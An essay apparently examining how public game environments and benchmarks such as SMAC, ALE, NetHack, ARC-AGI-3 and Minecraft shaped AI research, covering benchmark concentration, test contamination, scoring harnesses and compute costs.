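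Availability alone doesn't explain this concentration. In the median task, researchers had created 62.5% of the datasets in use for that task, yet datasets made for other tasks accounted for 57.8% of use. In image generation, an extreme case, only 7.5% of papers used a dataset designed for the purpose. Researchers often used a famous dataset even when they had one made for their own problem, which fits the premise about reviewers better than the premise about cost.

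More recent figures suggest that reuse remains common. *AgentExpt* (2025) describes a collection of 108,825 AI papers in which the reuse rate for existing baselines stayed above 70% in recent years and sometimes passed 85%. This is weaker evidence of steering than the Gini coefficients, because comparing a new method with established ones is good practice and a high rate of reuse could involve a handful of baselines or thousands.

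### What a field loses without shared tests

Koch and colleagues also explain why some concentration is healthy. A well-funded institution can pay for a dataset once, and everyone else can use it. Researchers who agree on a measure can quickly see whether a new idea is better, without a long theoretical debate. They also need to use a benchmark heavily to find out whether it measures what it should.

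By contrast, research on recommender systems, which choose what to show people on shopping or video sites, has no standard way to test its methods, according to Dehghani and colleagues. Researchers use the same few public datasets but divide them differently and calculate different scores. In one case, changing the score reversed the ranking of the same methods. Researchers can therefore easily find a test that suits their method, and readers can't tell whether the field is progressing. The same paper cites an earlier analysis that attributed a decade of stagnation in search engine research to comparisons with weak baselines.

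SMAC's history supports this defence. Ellis and colleagues could show with one set of experiments that a large body of work shared a weakness, because so many researchers had used the same maps. Many of the toy problems used before SMAC may have had the same weakness, but checking them one by one would have taken far more work, and few people would have cared about any single result.

### OpenAI Universe, a release that didn't take hold

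A release does not automatically steer research, as OpenAI Universe shows. OpenAI launched it in December 2016, a month after DeepMind and Blizzard announced their plans for StarCraft II. Universe offered more than a thousand games, websites and other programs. The agent saw the screen's pixels and used a virtual keyboard and mouse through a remote-desktop connection, so in principle it could learn to use any software a person could. OpenAI was already one of the best-known AI laboratories, and it provided an example agent. But Universe never became a standard benchmark, and OpenAI later retired it and directed users to an interface for old console games.

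Universe most likely fell out of use because experiments were slow and unreliable. Its programs ran in real time, whereas an Atari emulator can run many times faster than the original console. RL agents of the time needed millions of attempts to learn even much simpler tasks from pixels. The remote connection also added unpredictable delays, which made experiments difficult to repeat exactly. Dehghani and colleagues list this kind of inconvenience among the common reasons benchmarks fall out of use.

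Universe posed an important problem, since AI companies now sell agents that operate ordinary software by looking at the screen. Those agents learned a great deal from text and images before they used a mouse, and that kind of training was not available in 2016. The experience with Universe suggests that researchers gather around releases that let them make progress with the methods they already have. This also explains why SMAC attracted more academic groups than the full game of StarCraft II did.

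Most benchmarks are far less popular than SMAC. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) compares papers that introduced safety benchmarks for language models with other papers on the subject. The benchmark papers tended to have more GitHub stars, which programmers use to mark software they like, but did not differ significantly on the other three measures of adoption. This suggests that their popularity may not extend to academic research. The few benchmarks that become the standard may still strongly influence which problems researchers choose, but an average over many papers would hide these cases.

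### Fashion, funding and prestige

A popular release often coincides with other reasons to study its problem, and fashion is the hardest of these to separate out. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) reports that benchmark papers have made up a growing share of AI research, especially since 2022, and that they concentrate on language models, reasoning, and systems that combine text with images or other media. The number of papers using three well-known tests, MATH, GSM8K and MMLU, has risen sharply since 2023. All three had been public since 2021 or earlier, so their release can't explain the rise two years later. The success of ChatGPT can explain it, because it made the subject popular and drew researchers to tests that already existed.

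Funding can shape both the release of a dataset and the research that uses it. Koch and colleagues found that companies, the US military or the Chinese government were the only funders of four of the eight most-used face recognition datasets. Those four accounted for about a third of all use. Governments and companies that want face recognition can pay for both datasets and research on them, so you can't tell from the number of papers on a dataset how many were written because the dataset was available.

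Datasets introduced by just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140 uses that the same team traced. Researchers may have chosen these datasets for the institutions' prestige, but rich institutions can also afford larger and better datasets, and some have data that nobody else can get. Koch and colleagues suspect that success and prestige reinforce each other, but acknowledge that their study doesn't show whether the institutions' interests shaped the research that followed.

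StarCraft II allows a rough comparison that holds some of these influences constant, because SMAC and the full game share an engine, a studio and a licence. Academic MARL favoured SMAC, where experiments take fewer resources, even though DeepMind's full-game environment had a more famous laboratory behind it and far more publicity. The comparison isn't clean, because the full game suits researchers who train a single agent and SMAC suits those who train teams. AlphaStar had also beaten professional players just before SMAC appeared, which left smaller groups with less to gain from the full game. Still, the resources an experiment needed seem to have mattered more here than the reputation of whoever released the environment.

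A better test would track many similar problems, only some of which received an environment, and compare how much research each attracted before and after the releases. None of these studies does that. Their evidence supports both premises reasonably well and shows that work concentrates, but it doesn't show how much of that concentration a release causes.

### Problems that no game poses

The qualities that make games convenient also exclude certain problems. A game has a score, so it can't be used to study problems where the hard part is working out what people want. An agent can restart a game any number of times, which removes the difficulty of learning when mistakes are harmful or permanent. The rules usually stay fixed during an experiment, whereas people change their behaviour in response to a new system.

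Recommender systems have all three of these difficulties. A click is a poor measure of whether someone is glad to have watched a video. A company can't show its customers millions of bad recommendations while an agent learns. Its existing records come from people reacting to its old system, so they don't show how the same people would have reacted to a different one. Dehghani and colleagues point out that there are also too many possible combinations of users and items to record. A public dataset can cover a small part of the problem, but it can't provide users who react to new recommendations.

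Robots raise a different difficulty because they operate in the physical world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1990 that AI researchers had become too attached to games and should study machines that interact with their surroundings. Researchers can now do part of this work in simulators, though someone has to build each one and check it against reality. Other important problems depend on private data, such as medical records or logs from self-driving cars, which only a few institutions hold.

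Players of ordinary online games cooperate with strangers, keep promises and learn over weeks. Researchers could use games to study these neglected problems if people built environments for them. EVE Online could be used to study several, but outside researchers can't use DeepMind's copy. Public benchmarks rarely include such problems, partly because a single experiment would take so long, so even a free release might attract few researchers.

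## Whether open releases speed up progress

SMAC drew many researchers to one problem, but that doesn't show that it made AI advance faster. Whether it did depends partly on what counts as progress. Higher scores on the released game are the easiest to document, since every paper reports them. Methods that also work on other problems are more valuable, because a program that only plays Breakout has few uses, but the evidence for them has to come from outside the game. A release can also let more people contribute. The best evidence of that is strong results from groups with no link to the studio or laboratory that built the release.

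A release can produce one of these without the others. For example, a laboratory can set a record with a method that works on only one game and costs more than any university could spend.

### From release to strong play

The table shows the time between each of four releases and strong play by AI agents. NetHack is a free game from 1987 in which the player fetches an amulet from the bottom of a randomly generated dungeon and carries it back out. In June 2020, Facebook's AI researchers released the NetHack Learning Environment, which lets agents play the game at high speed.

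| Release | Result | Time since release | Who achieved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE, July 2012 | DQN beats earlier methods on six of seven Atari games, December 2013 | 1 year 5 months | DeepMind, which had no part in building ALE |
| ALE | DQN reaches at least 75% of a human tester's score on 29 of 49 games, February 2015 | 2 years 7 months | DeepMind, with two of ALE's developers |
| ALE | Agent57 passes the human baseline on all 57 standard games, March 2020 | 7 years 8 months | DeepMind |
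| SC2LE, August 2017 | AlphaStar beats two professionals, December 2018 | 1 year 4 months | DeepMind, which co-built SC2LE |
| SC2LE | AlphaStar ranks above 99.8% of players, October 2019 | 2 years 2 months | DeepMind |
| NetHack Learning Environment, June 2020 | GPT-6 Astra wins a game, September 2026 | 6 years 3 months | An enthusiast using OpenAI's model |
| NetHack Learning Environment | A search program finds a win from nearly 80% of starting points, November 2026 | 6 years 5 months | Antithesis, a software-testing company |
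| ARC-AGI-3, March 2026 | GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one, September 2026 | 5 months | OpenAI's model, tested by the ARC Prize Foundation |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on an adapted one, November 2026 | Nearly 8 months | OpenAI's model |

The best AI systems scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it launched. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September scores, and TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports a score of 100% in November. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3%.

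Part of this steep rise comes from the scoring rule, which rewards efficiency as well as success. For each level $l$, the foundation compares the agent's number of actions, $a_l$, with a human baseline, $h_l$, which is the median among people who completed the level. The agent's efficiency on the level, $e_l$, is $(h_l/a_l)^2$, capped at 1.15. If an agent completes the first $k$ of a game's $L$ levels, its score, simplified from the formula in *Schema* (2026), is

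$$\frac{2}{L(L+1)}\,\min\left(\frac{k(k+1)}{2},\ \sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,e_l\right).$$

Later levels carry more weight in the score, and extra actions reduce it sharply. An agent that completes only the first four levels of a six-level game, using twice as many actions as people need, scores $\tfrac{10}{21} \times \tfrac{1}{4}$, or about 12%. With ten times as many actions, it would score about 0.5%. A model that scored under 1% in March could therefore have been finishing some levels very inefficiently. By September, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels when run on the adapted setup at its highest reasoning effort.

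The two setups differ in their *harness*, the code that connects a model to the game. The standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. These changes affected scores more than reasoning effort did. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted harness, well above its best standard score. Whether AI has mastered ARC-AGI-3 therefore depends on which harness is used to judge it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although the lower figure came from the standard harness.

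### Why the intervals prove little

GPT-6 Astra produced the strong results on both NetHack and ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026. These results came six years after the NetHack release and five months after the ARC-AGI-3 release, mainly because the two were released at different times. A general model improved for reasons that had little to do with either release, and both games then became much easier for AI. The shorter interval is therefore no evidence that ARC-AGI-3 was the better release.

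Computing power grew too. DQN's standard training run was 200 million frames per game, while Agent57 needed nearly 80 billion on its slowest game, about 400 times as many and the equivalent of about 42 years of continuous play. Few laboratories could have run that experiment in 2013 with any algorithm. Better methods also contributed. Castro cites an agent from 2023 that can reach superhuman scores after just under two hours of play, about a five-hundredth of what DQN had. ALE made that improvement easy to measure, but nobody can know how much of it would have happened without ALE.

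AlphaStar is weak evidence that *public* release speeds up progress, because it came from DeepMind, which had built SC2LE with Blizzard and would presumably have had the game, the interface and the replays under a private agreement anyway. Results from outsiders are more informative. Tencent researchers played no part in the release. In September 2018, 13 months after it, they announced agents that beat StarCraft II's strongest built-in opponents, which have unfair advantages, in the full game on one map.

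The first DQN paper is the best case in the table for open releases speeding up progress. None of its seven authors had built ALE, but they could start with dozens of games whose scores ALE already extracted, and they published within a year and a half of its release. The release probably saved them months of work, although a well-funded company could have adapted a few Atari games itself.

The table also leaves out releases that led to no comparable result, such as OpenAI Universe. Anyone who looks only at famous successes will overestimate how often a release leads to one.

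### NetHack was open and still resisted

NetHack is the clearest case of a game where something other than access limited progress. Its source code had been public for 33 years when the NetHack Learning Environment appeared. Yet in a 2021 competition, no agent came close to winning the game, and hand-written bots beat neural networks. In 2022, researchers released a dataset with records of about 1.5 million human games, although these lack the players' key presses.

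A winning game of NetHack can last hundreds of thousands of steps, much of the important information is hidden, and one mistake can end the game permanently. These difficulties remain even if the environment runs fast and needs little compute. In *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026), the Antithesis team counts two wins by bots before 2020, both on an older version of the game. One of those bots could predict the game's random numbers.

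The first recorded NetHack win by a language-model agent was played through a terminal on a public server, as a person would play, rather than through the learning environment. Kenny (*An LLM Beat NetHack*, 2026) had been trying to get models to win since at least January, when they struggled with a hand-built harness. In September, GPT-6 Astra wrote its own harness and won on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns. Kenny let it consult reference material, including the game's source code.

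Openness therefore probably helped, because a language model could learn about NetHack from decades of public code and player guides, either in training or by looking them up during play. The research release was much less important to this result, though it may have helped by making NetHack well known as an unsolved problem.

Antithesis also worked outside the learning environment. Its software explores possible continuations of a game to find one that wins, and succeeds within five minutes from nearly 80% of starting points. The median time for those it solves is under two minutes. This is impressive as search, but a program that can explore many continuations doesn't face permanent death as a player does. Ryan and colleagues describe the earlier wins by bots and AI agents, including Astra's, as narrow, relying on lucky starts and easier characters. Astra won one of three attempts, too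 few to show how reliable it is.

### Dota 2 and Portal had no research release

OpenAI Five reached the top level in Dota 2 without a release like SC2LE. Valve, which owns the game, had not published a package of practice tasks, replays and a research licence, but it provided a scripting API for players to write their own bots. OpenAI built its environment on that API, which returned the game state as numbers, limited to what the bot's team could see. OpenAI had chosen Dota 2 partly because it ran on Linux and had an API.

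In April 2019, after ten months of training, OpenAI Five beat the reigning Dota 2 world champions in two straight games. The match used only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters and left out some of its mechanics, but it still took place six months before AlphaStar's strongest published result in StarCraft II. Valve, the studio behind Dota 2, does not seem to have been an obstacle, since it had hosted OpenAI's demonstration matches at its championships in 2017 and 2018.

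OpenAI Five shows that a laboratory with enough computing power doesn't need prepared benchmarks or human replays, though OpenAI still needed Valve's API to access the game. Outside researchers could use the API too, but they had no common task or baseline to start from, and most could not have paid for the training.

Portal, Valve's 3D puzzle game, is a more recent example. Notebookcheck reports that an enthusiast called CozyBlaze had GPT-6 Astra play through the full game without a walkthrough. A modified version of SourcePauseTool froze the game while the model thought. This gave the model much the same advantage as SC2LE's lock-step play, but didn't depend on a research release.

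### What the Minecraft agents owed to open tools

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its own agents had completed Minecraft for the first time. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four copies of a general-purpose coding agent whose one goal was to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. They did it in 27 hours and 14 minutes, after writing 2,783 programs and dying 605 times.

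Each agent wrote a short JavaScript program, for example to walk to certain coordinates and mine all the iron ore within 16 blocks. Mineflayer, an open-source library for Minecraft bots, carried out the program and returned text about the result, so the agents never saw a picture of the game or pressed a key. The library also has a plugin that plans routes around obstacles.

Mineflayer solved much of the problem of perception and control. It gave the agents the exact positions of nearby blocks, even behind solid rock, and let them read the dragon's internal state. StarCraft II's raw interface simplifies that game in a similar way, but hides what the player's units can't see. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that playing from the screen with a keyboard and mouse is still much harder. Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, calls playing in real time from images alone "hard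 mode" in *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*.

The agents did their own planning. To find the underground portal they needed, one agent threw an item that flies towards it from each of two places, then calculated where the two paths crossed. That point was 43 metres from the portal. The team was much slower in the final fight, which took nearly 14 hours. Only about 21 hours into the run did an agent point out that crystals on nearby pillars kept healing the dragon. Gemini 4 Argon had learned a great deal about Minecraft and Mineflayer from its training data, so the agents may have had this information all along and failed to use it.

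In 2019, MineRL released recordings of people playing Minecraft, and in 2022 another project, MineDojo, named defeating the Ender Dragon as a long-term goal. But the Gemini agents used neither environment, and DeepMind did not train them specifically on either project's data. The agents relied most on Mineflayer, which volunteers built, and on what people had written publicly about the game. Microsoft, which owns Minecraft, had no part in the research.

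Hobbyists also used AI agents to kill the dragon before DeepMind did. Faldor and colleagues credit a community project in which a single Claude Opus 5 agent killed it on 15 September, on Normal difficulty. That agent had 37 high-level tools made for Minecraft, whereas the Gemini team had only the standard library and played on Easy. Another community project succeeded in a fixed world on Peaceful, the lowest difficulty. DeepMind describes its result as the first without game-specific tools written by people, which is a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. The result also comes from a single run, so the success rate is unknown.

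This is good evidence that open tools let more people contribute. Google could have written something like Mineflayer itself, but a hobbyist working alone would have found that much harder. Both still depended on models that only large companies could train.

### Methods that left the games

Some methods developed on Atari have worked elsewhere. In 2020, a Google team used an algorithm from Atari research, a descendant of DQN, to steer balloons in the stratosphere, including in a 39-day test over the Pacific. The algorithm chose when a balloon should rise or sink to catch a useful wind. The team included Bellemare, Machado and Castro, who all worked on ALE.

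Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) has had more influence. OpenAI introduced this RL algorithm in 2017 with tests on simulated robots and Atari games, then used it for OpenAI Five. It later used PPO to train language models, including the first ChatGPT, with a reward learned from people's ratings of the models' answers. Atari was only partly responsible for this success, since the simulated robots were just as central to the original tests, but a shared set of games helped OpenAI show quickly that the method was general.

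Dreamer, the earlier version of Dreamer 4, is another attempt at a general method. It found Minecraft diamonds through RL, without human recordings, after about nine days of continuous play. Keyon Vafa, a Harvard computer scientist quoted in Scientific American, was more impressed that the same algorithm could handle many different tasks. Researchers can test that generality more easily when dozens of environments are public.

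StarCraft II's influence is harder to trace outside games. The Faynt team followed AlphaStar's training stages in Melee, but Melee is also a competitive game with many available replays.

Castro is cautious about the whole record. RL has more and more practical uses, but most of them needed a team of RL experts, which suggests that the methods don't transfer easily. Researchers who concentrate on small gains in Atari scores may be fitting their algorithms to Atari. Castro would rather they used the familiar games to find out why an algorithm works, even if it doesn't beat the best score, and a saturated benchmark is still useful for that.

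The 2026 results on NetHack, Minecraft and ARC-AGI-3 reversed the direction of transfer, which now ran from general training to games. General models trained largely on text and code became good at games, and the games measured progress that came from this other training.

### Why some test games stay hidden

A published game may also end up in a model's training data. This can happen without the company training the model intending it, since the data can include public code, discussions and recorded play. If the model has already seen the levels or their solutions, a high score may reflect memory.

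Private test games don't fully solve the problem if they closely resemble the public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could ask a model to invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of examples, little in the private test would be new to the model. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which consist of static grid puzzles. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the benchmarks' number-to-colour code, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. This strongly suggests that the model had trained on ARC material, but not that it had seen the private puzzles.

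For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation tried to make the games different from existing video games and from one another. It treated two games as too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for tests the foundation runs itself, and 55 private games for its competition.

The semi-private set is less secure because testing a commercial model requires sending the games to its developer's servers. The scores of 99.9% and 100% come from this type of test. There is no sign that OpenAI trained on the games, but the competition offers better protection because its programs run offline.

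The public games are already a poor measure of new models. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports scores close to the maximum on all 25, which it describes as saturation of the public set only. Two of the models it tested came out after the games did, so they may have seen the games in training. Removing the games' names from the prompt reduced this risk, but a model might still recognise a game by how it looks or behaves. ARC Prize mentions a competition entrant who found that results on the public games didn't reliably predict the score on the hidden leaderboard.

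*AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) keeps 90 of its 100 games private for similar reasons. The team started with 7,500 games from the Apple App Store and Steam and selected popular ones that they could simplify into a few minutes of play. They couldn't publish the originals because of copyright, so a language model wrote a new version of each selected game in JavaScript, and people played it and asked for corrections. Each game took about 30 minutes to make on average, so the team can add new ones as old ones become familiar.

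Ying and colleagues released ten games with records of how people played them. The public games were about as hard for models as the full set, so if models later improve much faster on the public ten than on the hidden games, training on the public games is a likely cause. One weakness of this check is that the hidden games imitate famous ones. In a separate study, people rated the imitations' rules as very similar to the originals', so a model may know how to play a game whose code it has never seen.

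The team compared seven models with 106 people, who each played ten games for two minutes. The best model reached 8.5% of the human median. This is a geometric mean in which a game counts as 1 if the model gets nowhere and 100 if it matches the median person. A model that matched people on 65 games and failed completely on 35 would therefore score

$$100^{0.65} \times 1^{0.35} \approx 20.$$

The real models failed on 30% to 40% of the games and performed well below people on most of the rest. They included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which are several generations old, so the results don't show what current models can do.

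### What hidden tests cost outsiders

Keeping a benchmark's games secret protects its scores but makes the benchmark harder to check. Ellis and colleagues exposed SMAC's weakness by running blind agents on its maps, which they could do because the maps were public. Nobody outside the ARC Prize Foundation can run such an experiment on its 110 hidden games. Academic researchers are also limited to the public games, which are the most likely to be in a model's training data. The *Schema* team, for example, tested its agent on the 25 public games because the others are not available for general academic use.

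The foundation does publish its testing code, which has already proved useful. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when it could keep its reasoning and condense long conversations. It completed all six levels of one game, whereas no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but the foundation's later tests of Astra confirmed that these settings matter. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from both harnesses.

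A public sample with a hidden test seems the best compromise while a benchmark is still hard. Hidden games become less useful as scores approach 100%, so the foundation could then publish the semi-private set and let outsiders look for the kind of fault that went unnoticed in SMAC.

### Who can afford to use a release

Free access to a game doesn't remove the cost of the computing needed for experiments. DeepMind trained the final AlphaStar league on 384 specialised processors for 44 days, or about 400,000 processor-hours. Very few outsiders could repeat that training, even though they could download the same game.

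Language models have changed these costs, because an individual can now rent an agent that would have been far too expensive to train. The Minecraft team's run cost about $520 at public prices up to the dragon's defeat. The Portal run would have cost $571.18 at public prices, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, but CozyBlaze's $200 subscription covered it. People who rent a model can't see what it trained on or change how it learned, though, so they can demonstrate a new ability more easily than they can explain it.

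Systematic testing is still expensive. Each of Astra's runs on the semi-private games cost between $17,000 and $50,000, or roughly $315 to $905 per game. The foundation paid its human participants about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. A university group could afford to try Astra on a few games, but not to repeat the whole test ten times to measure how much luck affects the score.

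The ARC Prize competitions reduce this inequality by strictly limiting computing power. The 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2 drew 1,455 teams. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won this year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, and that all the winning solutions are open source and can run offline. Tufa Labs' score is close to GPT-6.2 Astra's on the standard harness, although the games and conditions were different and the winning entry was built for this one task. Some entrants still relied on a large company's earlier spending. For example, one of the summer's prize-winning entries started from a template that uses GPT-OSS-120B, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download.

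Fast simulators help small groups train agents from scratch. Craftax is an open research game that combines ideas from Minecraft and NetHack and runs on graphics processors. In *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, Cornelisse (2026) used PPO to train a small network of 14 million parameters for 20 billion steps, and it earned 71% of the maximum return. A single copy of StarCraft II would need more than seven years to produce that many steps at the fastest speed Vinyals and colleagues reported for full maps, with one action every 8 frames.
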